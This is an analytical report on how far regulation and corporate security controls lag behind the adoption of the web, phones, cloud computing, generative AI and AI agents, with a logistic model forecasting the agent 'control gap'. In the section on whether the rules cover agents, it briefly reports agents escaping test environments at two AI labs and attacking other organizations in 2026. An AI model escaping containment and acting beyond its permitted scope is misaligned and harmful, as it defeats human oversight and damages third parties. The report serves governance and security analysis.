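Guidance usually comes first because an agency can publish it without a legislature's approval. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in North Carolina, explains that the state's executive can set up inventories of AI systems and oversight teams by itself, but only the General Assembly can create public enforcement or let people sue.

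### The web and mobile devices

The first web guidance was a short NIST bulletin (1996) on the risks of reading and publishing web pages. A full guide to securing public web servers (Tracy, Jansen and McLarnon, 2002) came out more than six years later, after the worms Code Red and Nimda had attacked web servers worldwide.

The first binding law covered only websites that collected information from children under 13. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, operators had to get parents' consent and keep the information secure. A broader duty for businesses took longer. California's breach notification bill took only 225 days from introduction to the governor's approval, according to Plural Policy's *SB 1386* (2002), but by then the web had been spreading for seven years.

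The payment card standard came from private companies. Worldpay, a payment company, dates version 1.0 to December 2004, when the five big card brands required every merchant that accepted cards to comply. *Celebrating 20 Years*, by the PCI Security Standards Council, which now maintains the standard, puts the first release in September 2006. That date would lengthen the lag to 11.4 years. The council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) records that the brands founded the council that month and that it issued version 1.1. Visa had imposed its own security program on merchants from June 2001, so some online shops faced a compulsory standard well before either date. The card brands didn't need a statute because shops had to accept their terms to take cards.

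Massachusetts issued the first binding rule on mobile devices a month before NIST published its guide to the security of cell phones and handheld organizers (Jansen and Scarfone, 2008). The Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Code of Massachusetts Regulations* requires encryption of all personal information on "laptops or other portable devices", which Dark Reading's *Massachusetts' new data protection law reaches beyond its borders* took to include smartphones. According to NIST (2009), an earlier NIST guide to wireless networks had already discussed handheld devices.

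Massachusetts gave businesses more time to comply with its data security regulations than it first planned. Gainer and Seiver (2008), in *Businesses Given More Time to Comply with New Massachusetts Data Security Regulations*, reported an extension two months after the rules came out. The rules took effect on March 1, 2010, according to Littler's *Massachusetts Regulators Provide Significant Insight Into Enforcement of Stringent Information Security Regulations* (2010). The Massachusetts Office of Consumer Affairs and Business Regulation explained that the computer security requirements applied only where they were technically feasible, a limit that mattered for early phones.

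The National Information Assurance Partnership published its *Protection Profile for Mobile Device Fundamentals* in 2013, years after firms began giving out smartphones. The 133-page document lists security requirements for testing laboratories to use. Before then, buyers had no common American standard to check phones against.

### Cloud computing and generative AI

Official guidance started later for the cloud than for any other wave. The EU's cybersecurity agency published a risk assessment in November 2009, and NIST did not finalize its definition of cloud computing until September 2011. In December 2011, the US government created FedRAMP, a program under which cloud services must pass a security assessment before federal agencies use them. ISO/IEC 27017, an international standard for cloud security controls, followed in December 2015. The EU directive on network and information security,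 adopted in 2016, explicitly required cloud providers to secure their services and report incidents, and member states had until May 2018 to put it into national law.

The first two markers for generative AI cover AI in general. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary guide to finding and managing risks over the life of an AI system. Congress ordered it nearly two years before ChatGPT's release, so its publication two months after the release was a coincidence. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organization manages AI. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026), a paper about robots, classes it as a management-system standard that covers an organization's processes. A certificate therefore shows that a firm has procedures for AI, but not that a particular chatbot is safe to use.

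NIST has issued a detailed guide for every wave except agents, so the other four can be compared like for like. Its guide for web servers took 7.4 years, its guide for public cloud services took 5.7 years, and its guide for phones took 1.3 years. Its profile for generative AI, published in July 2024, took 1.7 years. By this measure, NIST responded to generative AI much faster than to the web or the cloud, but slightly slower than to smartphones.

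China moved faster than Europe on binding law. Its rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023, less than nine months after ChatGPT's release. The rules apply to companies that offer these services to the public in China, but not to those that only use the technology internally. They therefore place few duties on most of the firms counted in the adoption figures.

### From adoption to the first penalty

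A law can exist for years before anyone has to obey it, and longer before anyone pays for breaking it.

| Law | Adopted | Duties applied | First penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US children's online privacy law (web) | October 1998 (3.5 years) | April 2000 (5.0 years) | April 2001 (6.0 years) |
| Massachusetts data security rules (mobile) | September 2008 (1.2 years) | March 2010 (2.7 years) | None identified |
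| EU network security directive (cloud) | July 2016 (10.3 years) | May 2018 (12.2 years) | None identified |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (generative AI) | June 2024 (1.5 years) | August 2025 (2.7 years) | None by early December 2026 |

Congress gave the FTC one year to write detailed rules for the children's privacy law, and the FTC then gave websites six months to comply. A year after that, the FTC (2001) announced the first civil penalties under the law, a total of $100,000 that three website operators agreed to pay.

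The EU AI Act took effect in stages. *Dynamics of Socio-Institutional Asynchrony in Generative AI* (2026) counts 610 days, or 1.67 years, from ChatGPT's release to the Act's entry into force on August 1, 2024, but no company had new duties on that day. Bans on a short list of uses, such as social scoring, applied from February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025. The European Commission gained the power to investigate and fine those developers on August 2, 2026, which was 3.7 years after ChatGPT's release.

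The strictest duties on firms that use AI start later. Under the amended text that Liu summarizes, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products from August 2, 2028. Before the 2026 amendment, the dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The main obligations on adopters will therefore arrive five years after ChatGPT's release, the same lag as for the children's privacy law for websites. The AI Act's figure of 2.7 years is shorter mainly because it measures duties on a few developers.

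The study that counted the 610 days also simulated two ways of reducing the burden that builds up while institutions lag behind adoption. Passing the law a year earlier cut the simulated burden by 64.2%, while shortening the two-year rollout to one year cut it by 30.3%. The two strategies are about equally effective for each month they bring forward the turning point of the institutional response. The model places that point halfway through the rollout, so shortening the rollout by a year moves it only six months earlier.

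### The pacing problem

Law tends to change more slowly than technology, which is known as the pacing problem. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) attributes the idea to the legal scholar Gary Marchant and others, who saw it as a structural weakness of legal institutions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies it to AI, observing that the best systems improve noticeably from month to month while major legislation usually takes years.

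*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 proposed and enacted U.S. federal documents on AI whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and January 20, 2026. Several of the enacted documents took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment. An act on AI training for federal purchasing staff took 445 days. The longest delay was 664 days, for a section on weather research fellowships in a flood forecasting bill that mentions AI as a possible topic.

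These examples are weak evidence of how long a serious safeguard would take, since neither restricts how anyone uses AI. They also leave out every bill that failed. Hung and colleagues compare the delays with the gap of less than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The spread of AI through firms is a more useful comparison, because a new model version doesn't necessarily make a law out of date. At the average pace from November 2025 to October 2026, the share of American firms using AI would rise by about ten percentage points in 445 days.

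Lawmaking does not seem to have sped up. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT's release, and the act took more than three years to enter into force. California's breach notification law began to apply less than 17 months after it was introduced. Europe had a law for generative AI relatively soon because it was already working on one for older kinds of AI.

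The pacing problem looks different if it is measured by the share of firms already using a technology when the first duties applied. More than half of Canadian firms were online by the time the American children's privacy law took effect in April 2000. In January 2010, weeks before the Massachusetts rules applied, 27% of EU firms used mobile broadband. About 26% used cloud services in 2018, and 20% used some kind of AI in 2025. The lag was by far the longest for cloud computing, at 12 years, but cloud computing spread so slowly that only about a quarter of firms used it when the first duties applied. These rates come from different places and surveys, but they differ enough to suggest that lawmakers were latest, relative to adoption, with the web.

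### Too early or too late

In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma in regulating new technology. Early on, regulators can still change how a technology develops but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, people depend on it and changing it is expensive. If he was right, early rules should need frequent revision and late ones should achieve little.

The AI Act fits the first half of the dilemma. The original proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended use, which works poorly for a model that has many uses. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) reports on a panel of experts on European AI policy. One member recalled that the original approach could not handle general-purpose models well, and that the final version treated them somewhat separately. The panel was divided on whether the Act's risk-based approach would prove adequate as these models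 improved. About a third thought it likely, a quarter thought it unlikely, and 43% chose the midpoint.

Even the newer provisions may soon be out of date. The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than a set amount of computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that such thresholds may lose their usefulness, because developers can now make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers a question. NIST's guidance on phones also went out of date. Its 2008 guide covered cell phones and handheld organizers, and in June 2013 NIST replaced it with one on managing smartphones and tablets in organizations.

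The evidence for the second half of Collingridge's warning is weaker. When the FTC surveyed commercial children's websites in March 1998, 24% posted a privacy policy. By April 2001, a year after the law took effect, the share was 91%, according to a study the FTC cited. Posting a policy takes little effort and doesn't prove that a site follows it, and some of the rise may have happened without the law. Still, regulators acting five years into the web's spread changed a visible practice. The warning is more likely to hold for a change that would force firms to rebuild their systems, such as removing an agent from software that a whole company relies on.

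### Whether the rules cover agents

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents, although it covers the models they run on. After agents escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked other organizations in 2026, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the Act covers models that break out of a testing environment. In the same week, Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported that lawyers contested the Act's reach.

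The main obstacle is an exemption for research. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a Bloomberg report in which people familiar with the matter argued that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. In October, the Commission asked both companies for more information, including whether the agents had hit any organization based in the EU. Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, but in early December a spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was still assessing the replies. If the Commission proceeds, the case will clarify developers' duties, but businesses that give agents access to their accounts will learn little about their own.

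Of the 684 American federal documents that Hung and colleagues examined, only nine mention multi-agent risks, which arise when several AI systems interact, and only one describes measures against them in any detail. These are only some of the risks of agents, and nearly half of the documents mention security weaknesses in AI systems, many of which agents share. The sample leaves out most general laws and ends a month before NIST announced its agent standards initiative.

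OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, published a list of ten risks for AI agent applications in December 2025. The following month, Singapore released a voluntary framework that advises organizations to limit what their agents can access and to keep people accountable for what agents do.

In the United States, the newest commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The accord reached outside audits faster than most of the standards in the table, but it applies only to the companies that signed it, which build AI or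 the chips it runs on.

Liu proposes that a government has responded to a new technology only when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory review, or provides funds or other material help to those affected. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. Liu designed this test for robots, but it also suits agents. Under it, neither the accord nor NIST's request for comments on agent standards ends the rule lag. A formal EU investigation would end it, but only for the companies that develop the models.

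## How long firms take to control what they adopt

Large British organizations took about two years to write rules for the phones and tablets that staff connected to their systems, and more than three to install software that could enforce those rules. Two-factor login, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, reached nearly half of British businesses more than nine years after cloud services did. Formal policies on generative AI lag more than two years behind its permitted use. These lags are rough estimates because the surveys give the share of firms with a control in a given year, not when each firm introduced it.

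### Six steps to a working control

To control a technology, a firm has to notice that staff are using it, list the systems involved, name an owner, write a rule, set up a way to enforce it, and check that the enforcement works. If a sales team connects an AI agent to its mailbox, for example, the security staff must find out that the agent exists and record which accounts it can reach. Someone must take responsibility for the agent and decide what it may send. The firm must then limit the agent's permissions to match and read its logs to check that the limit holds.

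The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes a question close to each step. The questions are about security in general. The survey covers a random sample of 2,112 UK businesses, questioned between August and December 2025.

| Step | What tends to delay it | Closest survey question | All businesses | Large businesses |
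|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the use | Staff can start without asking | Uses security monitoring tools or monitors users | 48% | 91% |
| List the systems | Many departments buy their own | Has a list of critical assets | 29% | 70% |
| Name an owner | The technology crosses departments | Has board-level responsibility for cyber security | 31% | 68% |
| Write a rule | Legal, security and business staff must agree | Has a formal policy on cyber risks | 36% | 89% |
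| Enforce the rule | It takes money, skills and products that support it | Requires two-factor login somewhere | 47% | 90% |
| Check that it works | Nothing visibly breaks if nobody does it | Audited its weaknesses in the past year | 18% | – |

Firms don't always take the steps in this order. More businesses require two-factor login than have a formal policy, probably because a small firm can turn on a setting in software it already rents without writing a policy. Almost all large firms have a policy, so having one is little evidence of how well they control what they adopt.

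A supplier can also delay enforcement. One medium-sized wholesale or retail business told DSIT's interviewers that its new customer management software did not support multi-factor login. The firm had adopted the software even though the interviewee had already raised the problem.

Staff may not understand the policies their firms write. In PwC's *Information security breaches survey* (2012), only 26% of British organizations with a security policy thought their staff understood it very well. PwC's *Information Security Breaches Survey 2014* (2014) found that 70% of companies whose staff understood the policy poorly had suffered breaches involving staff, compared with 41% of those whose staff understood it well. This difference overstates the effect of explaining a policy, because firms that explain their policies well probably also take more of the other precautions that prevent breaches.

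### Phones, the web and the cloud

One way to estimate how long firms take to control a technology is to take the share of firms that used it in one year and find how much later the same share had a given control. This assumes that the two surveys cover similar firms. It also misses firms that never introduce the control, so the result describes firms near that point on the adoption curve rather than the average firm.

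Phones provide the best early evidence of how long firms take to control what they adopt. PwC's 2012 survey covered 447 organizations that chose to take part, nearly five years after the first iPhone. Among large organizations, 75% let staff connect smartphones or tablets to their systems, but only 39% encrypted the data on them. About 41% had device management software, which lets a firm change settings on a phone or erase it remotely. Among small businesses, 34% let the devices connect and had done nothing to reduce the risk.

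By 2014, 75% of large organizations had issued a policy on mobile devices and 64% had device management software. A year later, PwC (2015) found that 70% had a policy and 49% had the software. Few firms would remove such software within a year, so the fall probably means that different kinds of organizations answered. The 2015 figures came from only 138 large organizations. Small businesses were far behind in both years, and only 14% had device management in 2015.

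A policy could exist for a long time without much effect. In a 2013 survey for the security company Kaspersky, only one company in eight had fully implemented a policy for mobile devices (*1 in 8 companies has a fully implemented mobile device security policy*). PwC's figure a year later was 75%, too large a rise to be real growth, so many firms had evidently issued a policy without putting it into practice. However, Kaspersky surveyed different companies and sells products for implementing such policies. The training organization SANS surveyed 576 IT professionals in late 2013, and Trusted Computing Group's *Fear and Loathing in BYOD* reports that they blamed weak technical enforcement for the long-term threats from employees' own devices.

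Firms took longer to control their use of the web. In PwC's series, the share of British organizations with a written security policy rose from 14% in 2000 to 40% in 2006 and 55% in 2008. About half of Canadian firms were online by 1999. If British firms went online at a similar time, it took about nine more years for half of them to have a written security policy.

Two editions of the same government survey show a still longer lag for the cloud. The 2017 edition found that 49% of British businesses used the cloud in 2016. In late 2025, only 47% required two-factor login for their network or even one application, though it had been on sale throughout that period.

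| Technology and control | Share using the technology | Share with the control | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, written security policy | 53% (Canada, 1999) | 55% (UK, 2008) | About 9 years |
| Phones, written policy | 75% (large UK organizations, 2012) | 75% (2014) | About 2 years |
| Phones, device management | 75% (large UK organizations, 2012) | 49% (2015) | More than 3 years |
| Cloud, two-factor login | 49% (UK businesses, 2016) | 47% (2025) | More than 9 years |

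The web and phone lags would probably be longer for ordinary firms, because organizations that volunteer for a security survey tend to take security seriously. In 2014, 60% of the small businesses that volunteered for PwC's survey had a written security policy. Eleven years later, 52% of small businesses and 31% of micro businesses, the smallest firms, had one in DSIT's random sample.

There are too few surveys of unapproved cloud services and cloud access settings to estimate how long firms took to control them. There are better figures on whether firms check the suppliers that hold their data, and progress there has been poor. In 2012, 56% of small businesses made no checks on the security of their external providers. In 2025, only 15% of all UK businesses formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers. Among large firms the share was 48%, about the same as in most recent years.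 Adoption of some controls seems to level off well before most firms have them.

### Policies on AI

ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, surveys its global network about AI policies. The share of organizations with a formal, comprehensive policy rose from 15% in 2024 to 28% in 2025 (ISACA, *Digital trust pros say increased AI skills and knowledge needed*). In 2026 it reached 38%, while another 30% had a limited policy and 25% had none (ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026).

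In 2024, 42% of organizations in ISACA's survey permitted staff to use generative AI. Two years later, the share with a formal policy was still below 42%, and at the latest pace it would reach that level about two and a half years after permission did. That is close to the lag for written rules on phones. The lag behind actual use was often longer, because staff often started using AI before it was permitted. ISACA's respondents work for organizations that employ auditors and security specialists, so the figures are probably too high for firms in general.

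DSIT's random sample gives a lower figure. In late 2025, 21% of UK businesses had adopted some AI tools, and another 10% were adopting them or considering it. Of these two groups combined, 24% had security practices for managing AI risks, 38% planned to introduce them within 12 months, and 31% had no plans. Even if all the firms with such practices had already adopted AI, they would make up only about 35% of adopters.

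IBM's yearly study of data breaches is the most quoted source on AI controls. The latest edition covers 602 organizations that had a breach between March 2025 and February 2026. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) compares IBM's latest results with the previous year's.

| Share of breached organizations | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy in place | 37% | 32% |
| AI policy still in development | 22% | 33% |
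| No AI policy | 41% | 35% |

The five-point fall in IBM's figures does not show that firms are abandoning their policies, because IBM studies different organizations each year and chance could produce a fall that size in samples of 600. The sample is also not random, and IBM's researchers think it leans toward organizations with mature security programs. The steady rise in ISACA's figures is better evidence of the trend. The growing share of policies in development suggests that many firms decide to have a rule but get stuck before finishing it, which is a reason to doubt the plans that British businesses reported to DSIT.

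IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 40% of the breached organizations used access controls on AI models and data. Roughly one in five had suffered an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92% of those lacked proper access controls. If the 40% and 92% figures use the same definition of access controls, nearly half of the organizations without such an attack had them, compared with 8% of those with one. The difference may be exaggerated, because a firm that has just suffered an attack is likely to judge its earlier controls harshly.

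IBM's headline figures probably overstate how many organizations regularly audit for unsanctioned AI. The share fell from 34% to 29% between the two reports. IBM (2025) gave the 34% as a share of organizations that already had a policy, so it would be about 13% of the whole sample. If the 29% has the same base, only about 9% of breached organizations in the latest study did such audits.

### AI that nobody approved

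In Okta's survey *AI Agents at Work 2026*, 52% of employees used AI tools without approval, while 90% of executives were confident they could see how AI was being used. Okta sells login and access software, so it benefits when companies worry about this gap. But the result fits the early years of personal phones at work, when many IT departments missed or ignored their use.

In IBM's study, the share of breached organizations with a security incident involving unsanctioned AI rose from 20% to 43% in a year. The increase may be partly due to wording, since IBM's 2025 release describes the 20% as organizations that had a breach because of such AI, which is a narrower category. But the increase is too large to dismiss, given how much AI use rose over the same period.

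A written ban does little to reveal this kind of use. To find it, a firm has to check login records, network traffic and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Employees who pay for their own accounts and use them on their own phones don't appear in any of these.

The later steps depend on the earlier ones. In ISACA's 2026 poll of people who work in auditing, security and risk, 56% did not know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, and 39% did not know whether their organization had a documented process for shutting one down. A firm with no list of its AI systems and no owner for each could hardly answer either question.

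### How well firms control their agents

Nearly all the figures on agent controls come from companies that sell such controls. The most informative survey is one the Cloud Security Alliance ran in January 2026, which received 418 responses from IT and security professionals. Token Security, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped design it.

According to Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), 68% of respondents were highly confident in their visibility into agents, but 82% had discovered at least one previously unknown agent in the past year. The headline overstates this, because a discovered agent is no longer unknown. Discoveries can even be a good sign, since they can mean that a firm is checking for agents. Still, the 41% who made such discoveries several times evidently had no reliable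 way to learn of new agents as they appeared.

In Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 59% of respondents clearly documented each agent's purpose and 68% reviewed agents' permissions, but 59% monitored agents only periodically and 21% had a formal process for retiring them. Although 66% said they had clear limits on what agents could do, only 11% automatically blocked an agent that went beyond its scope. Others required a person's approval (38%) or a log entry (24%). An organization can therefore have rules for its agents, a list of them and a review process, and still find out about a violation after it has happened.

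A different survey, of 750 technology executives for Gravitee (2026), which sells software for managing agents, is the source of two widely quoted figures that are easy to confuse with these. The first is that 82% of executives are confident in their policies on agents, and the second is that firms monitor 47.1% of their agents. Gravitee's press release reverses the second figure, giving 47% as the share of agents that are neither monitored nor secured. The press release is probably wrong, because Intelligibberish's *88% of Organizations Report AI Agent Security Incidents* (2026) gives 47.1% as the monitored share and an article on longform.social gives 53% as the unmonitored share, which add up to about 100%.

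On either reading, firms monitor about half of the agents they know about. The true share must be lower, because respondents cannot count agents they have not found.

Confidence depends on who is surveyed. Of the executives Okta surveyed, 90% were confident of their visibility. In Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), a survey of 306 security chiefs, only 47% were confident that they could identify every agent, and 46% that they could control agents' access centrally. The questions differ, but security chiefs are also closer to the systems. Even specialists can be too optimistic. In a survey for the security company Cequence, 94% of IT and security leaders were confident that their agents had only the access they needed, but only 33% limited agents to that access when setting them up.

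Data collected directly from firms' systems would not depend on how confident firms are in their controls. *2026 State of AI Security* (Woo, 2026) describes data that the security company Orca collected from the cloud systems of more than 1,200 organizations in the second quarter of 2026. It concludes that AI adoption had outpaced AI security in practically every respect Orca measured. The data cover only organizations that use Orca's scanning software, and these organizations probably have better controls than most.

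### Why agents could be quicker or slower to control

Firms adopting agents start with controls they lacked when phones and cloud services arrived. In DSIT's survey, 73% of businesses already restricted administrators' rights to particular users, and most large firms had monitoring, policies and two-factor login. If an agent had its own identity, a firm could add it to the same system and limit its access as it would an employee's.

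That works less well in practice because firms built their login systems for people, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprises Are in a “Time-to-Trust” Phase* (2026), which reports on a survey commissioned by the identity company Strata. An agent that runs overnight can't confirm a login on a phone, so it usually holds a stored key, which anyone who steals it can use. Fewer than half of the breached organizations in IBM's 2026 study secured such non-human identities in their AI systems.

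Software suppliers could shorten the lag between adoption and control, especially for small firms. After the 2024 intrusions into its customers' data, the cloud provider Snowflake made two-factor login the default for people using newly created accounts. New customers got the control without having to notice a problem, put someone in charge of it or write a policy. The few companies that supply most office software could likewise ship AI agents with narrow permissions and logging turned on. But they have a reason not to, because an agent that stops to ask for access is less impressive to use.

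Customers can push suppliers to control what they adopt. The share of large UK businesses that required suppliers to hold some security certificate rose from 21% to 41% in a year, according to DSIT. Okta's *AI agent security is now a priority for enterprise buyers* (2026) reports a small study in which 98% of buyers said they would weigh controls on AI agents when renewing contracts. The figures on certificates are better evidence than buyers' stated intentions, but the certificates mostly cover a supplier's general security, not its agents.

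Other features of agents make them hard to control quickly. An agent that acts through an employee's account has that employee's permissions, and the logs may record its actions under the employee's name, so even a firm that monitors its users closely could fail to notice that one of them is software. In the Token survey, 40% of respondents said that unknown agents had appeared in rented software with built-in automation. When a supplier adds an agent in an update, the firm has to start again from the first step with a product it thought it had already approved.

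Agents also change faster than firms revise their rules. Only 23% of UK businesses with security policies had created, updated or reviewed them in the three months before DSIT's survey. The same policy wording that let staff use a chatbot in early 2025 could by that summer have covered a product that operated other companies' applications.

Firms can also let controls lapse. In one year, the share of small UK businesses with a formal security policy fell from 59% to 52%, and the share that assessed their cyber risks fell from 48% to 41%. With agents, the weak point is retiring them. Only 19% of respondents to the Token survey were highly confident that they fully retired their agents, and a forgotten agent may keep its access after the person who set it up has left.

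The lag will probably vary more by kind of agent than by firm. When an agent is part of a major supplier's office software, the supplier could turn on enforcement by default within months of a serious incident. Agents that employees build themselves have no supplier to do this. They are also the hardest to notice. 51% of the Token respondents said that unknown agents had emerged in internal automation or scripting, more than anywhere else.

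## Forecasting when AI agents will outrun controls

If AI agents spread as fast as AI has since 2023, and firms take two and a half years to control them, about 10% of American firms will be using agents without a working control by late 2028, and about 30% by 2033. Faster adoption would move the first date to 2027, and slower adoption would move it to 2031. These dates come from a simple model, and its inputs are much less reliable than its arithmetic. The same kind of forecast, made for cloud computing in 2018, would have been too low.

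### A model of the control gap

The model assumes that adoption follows a logistic curve and that every firm has a working control exactly L years after it adopts. The share of firms with a control today is then the share that had adopted L years ago, so the control gap is

G(t) = A(t) - A(t - L)

Here A(t) is the adoption rate at time t. The curve has slope b, midpoint m and, to begin with, a ceiling of 100%.

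Firms that adopt widen the gap, and firms that complete a control narrow it. The number completing a control this month equals the number that adopted L years ago, so the gap peaks when adoption is growing exactly as fast as it was L years earlier. A logistic curve climbs equally fast at equal distances before and after its midpoint, so the peak comes at m + L/2. Its height is

A(m + L/2) - A(m - L/2) = 1 / (1 + e^(-bL/2)) - 1 / (1 + e^(bL/2))

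which simplifies to

(e^(bL/2) - 1) / (e^(bL/2) + 1) = tanh(bL/4)

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is almost equal to the number in its brackets when that number is small, and levels off at 1 when it is large. The peak depends only on the product of slope and lag, so a technology that spreads twice as fast needs controls in half the time to keep the peak the same. The table uses slopes of about 0.15 for the cloud and about 0.5 for AI.

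| Slope | Control lag | Peak gap, share of all firms | Years with a gap above 10% | Uncontrolled firm-years per 100 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 4 years | 15% | 17.6 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 4 years | 46% | 12.1 | 400 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 years | 15% | 5.3 | 120 |

The last column does not depend on the slope. Each firm goes without a control for L years, so 100 firms with a lag of four years accumulate 400 firm-years without the control, whether they adopt over ten years or fifty. On a graph, the curve for controls is the adoption curve moved L years to the right, so the area between the curves is L times the ceiling. Faster adoption leaves more firms without the control at once, but over a shorter period.

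An employee's mistake with an agent usually hurts one firm, so the expected damage from mistakes grows with the total time, summed across firms, that agents are used without controls. Intruders who break into a shared supplier can reach all its exposed customers at once, as those who used Drift's connections did in 2025. For such attacks, the peak number of exposed firms matters more, so fast adoption is worse than slow adoption even if each firm adds controls equally quickly.

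Real firms have different lags. If every firm eventually gets a control, the total is the average lag times the ceiling. Firms that never get one create a permanent gap, which the simple model omits.

### Putting in the numbers for agents

Based on McKinsey's 2026 survey, a rough estimate is that 6% of American firms were scaling agents in the autumn, or 17% including pilots and experiments. There is little evidence on the slope. Among large organizations in that survey, the share scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, a slope of 0.59. Among smaller ones it rose from 21% to 22%, a slope of 0.06. The slope for all respondents together was about 0.31. For comparison, AI overall has had a slope of about 0.5 in American firms, and generative AI alone may have come close to 0.9 in Europe.

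A range of 0.3 to 0.9 covers most of this evidence but leaves out the near standstill among smaller organizations. If that standstill continued, the control gap would never pass 4% of firms, assuming a lag of two and a half years. That would be surprising, because AI use among very small American firms also stalled in early 2026 and then grew.

Earlier waves suggest a lag of about two and a half years for a written policy, perhaps four for software that enforces it, and nine or more for a control like two-factor login on cloud services. A supplier that builds the control into its product might cut the lag to one year. The table gives the peak gap for each combination, capped at 100%.

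| Slope | 1-year lag | 2.5-year lag | 4-year lag | 9-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7% | 19% | 29% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 0.9 | 22% | 51% | 72% | 97% |

A survey that Token Security paid for gives a rough check on the lag. Only 11% of its respondents automatically blocked an agent that went beyond its scope. Early in a logistic curve, adoption grows almost exponentially, so the share of adopters with a control is about e^(-bL), where b is the slope and L is the lag in years. If that share is 11%, a slope of 0.5 gives a lag of 4.4 years, and slopes of 0.9 and 0.3 give 2.5 and 7.4 years. Agents are about three years old at most, so nobody can have observed a lag of 4.4 years. More likely, a few firms set up blocking quickly, and how long the rest will take is unknown.

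Measured lags also leave out agents a firm has not found. Liu similarly notes of governments and robots that a sector can respond quickly to the deployments it sees while reports cover only a small share of all deployments. A company that secures every registered agent within a month may seem quick, but an unregistered agent someone in accounting built last year remains uncontrolled until somebody finds it.

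Starting from 6% in October 2026, with a lag of two and a half years, the model gives these dates.

| Slope | Gap in October 2026 | Gap passes 10% of firms | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3% | 2031 | 19% in 2037 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 2028 | 30% in 2033 |
| 0.9 | 5% | 2027 | 51% in 2031 |

By this measure, agents have already outrun controls at the firms that use them, because between half and nine tenths of those firms have no working control. They are a small share of all firms only because few firms use agents. Including pilots and experiments, 8% to 15% of all firms already use agents without a working control. Trials probably should be included, since a trial agent connected to a real mailbox can do as much damage as a permanent one.

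The date on which the gap passes 10% depends mostly on adoption. With a slope of 0.5, lengthening the lag from two and a half years to nine brings that date forward by less than a year, from late 2028 to the end of 2027, because almost no adopter has had time to finish its controls by then. The lag has a much larger effect on how high the gap later rises, so firms that shorten it now will see most of the benefit in the 2030s.

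One supplier decision could make the assumption of a constant lag wrong. If the main office software companies limited every agent's permissions by default at the start of 2029, a firm that had adopted an agent the month before would get the control on the same day as one that had adopted in 2026. With a slope of 0.5, the gap would reach at most about 16% of firms and then fall sharply. The remaining gap would mainly involve agents that firms had built themselves.

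### The same forecast for cloud computing

Eurostat's figures for cloud use were 19% in 2014 and 26% in 2018. A logistic curve through those two points, with a ceiling of 100%, has a slope of 0.10 and projects 42% for 2025. The actual rate was 52.7%, even without British firms, which the earlier figures included. The pandemic is one likely reason for the faster growth, and a curve fitted in 2018 could not have accounted for it.

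The forecast of the control gap would have been worse. The best evidence on control lags at the time came from phones, where large British organizations took a little over three years to install software that enforced their rules. With a slope of 0.10 and a lag of three years, the forecast gap would have peaked at about 8% of firms.

Two-factor login has lagged behind cloud use among British businesses. In 2017, 59% used cloud services, but in late 2025 only 47% required two-factor login for anything. Even if cloud use had stopped growing in 2017, at least 12% of businesses would have been using the cloud without this control in late 2025. If cloud use kept growing at the pace of the EU as a whole, the share would be over 30%. Either share could be higher, because some firms that required two-factor login may not have used the cloud.

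The lag was the larger mistake. Correcting it from three years to nine would have raised the forecast peak from 8% to 22%, while correcting the slope from 0.10 to 0.15 would have raised it only to 11%. Forecasts for agents could easily repeat this mistake, because the two-and-a-half-year figure also describes written policies, which firms produce much sooner than they enforce them.

### Why early curves give unreliable ceilings

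The forecasts above assume that every firm will eventually use agents. An analyst might prefer to estimate the ceiling from the data, but this rarely works early in a technology's spread. Three adoption rates at equal intervals, y1, y2 and y3, fix a logistic curve exactly, and its ceiling is

K = (y2²(y1 + y3) - 2·y1·y2·y3) / (y2² - y1·y3)

The Sofia Globe's *Eurostat* reports EU AI adoption rates of 8.1% in 2023, 13.5% in 2024 and 20.0% in 2025, and the formula gives a ceiling of 36.9% from these rates. The formula's denominator is 182.25 minus 162, a small difference between two large numbers, so a slight change in any rate changes the ceiling a lot.

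| Change to the data | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| None (8.1%, 13.5%, 20.0%) | 36.9% |
| 2025 rate unrounded, 19.95% | 36.3% |
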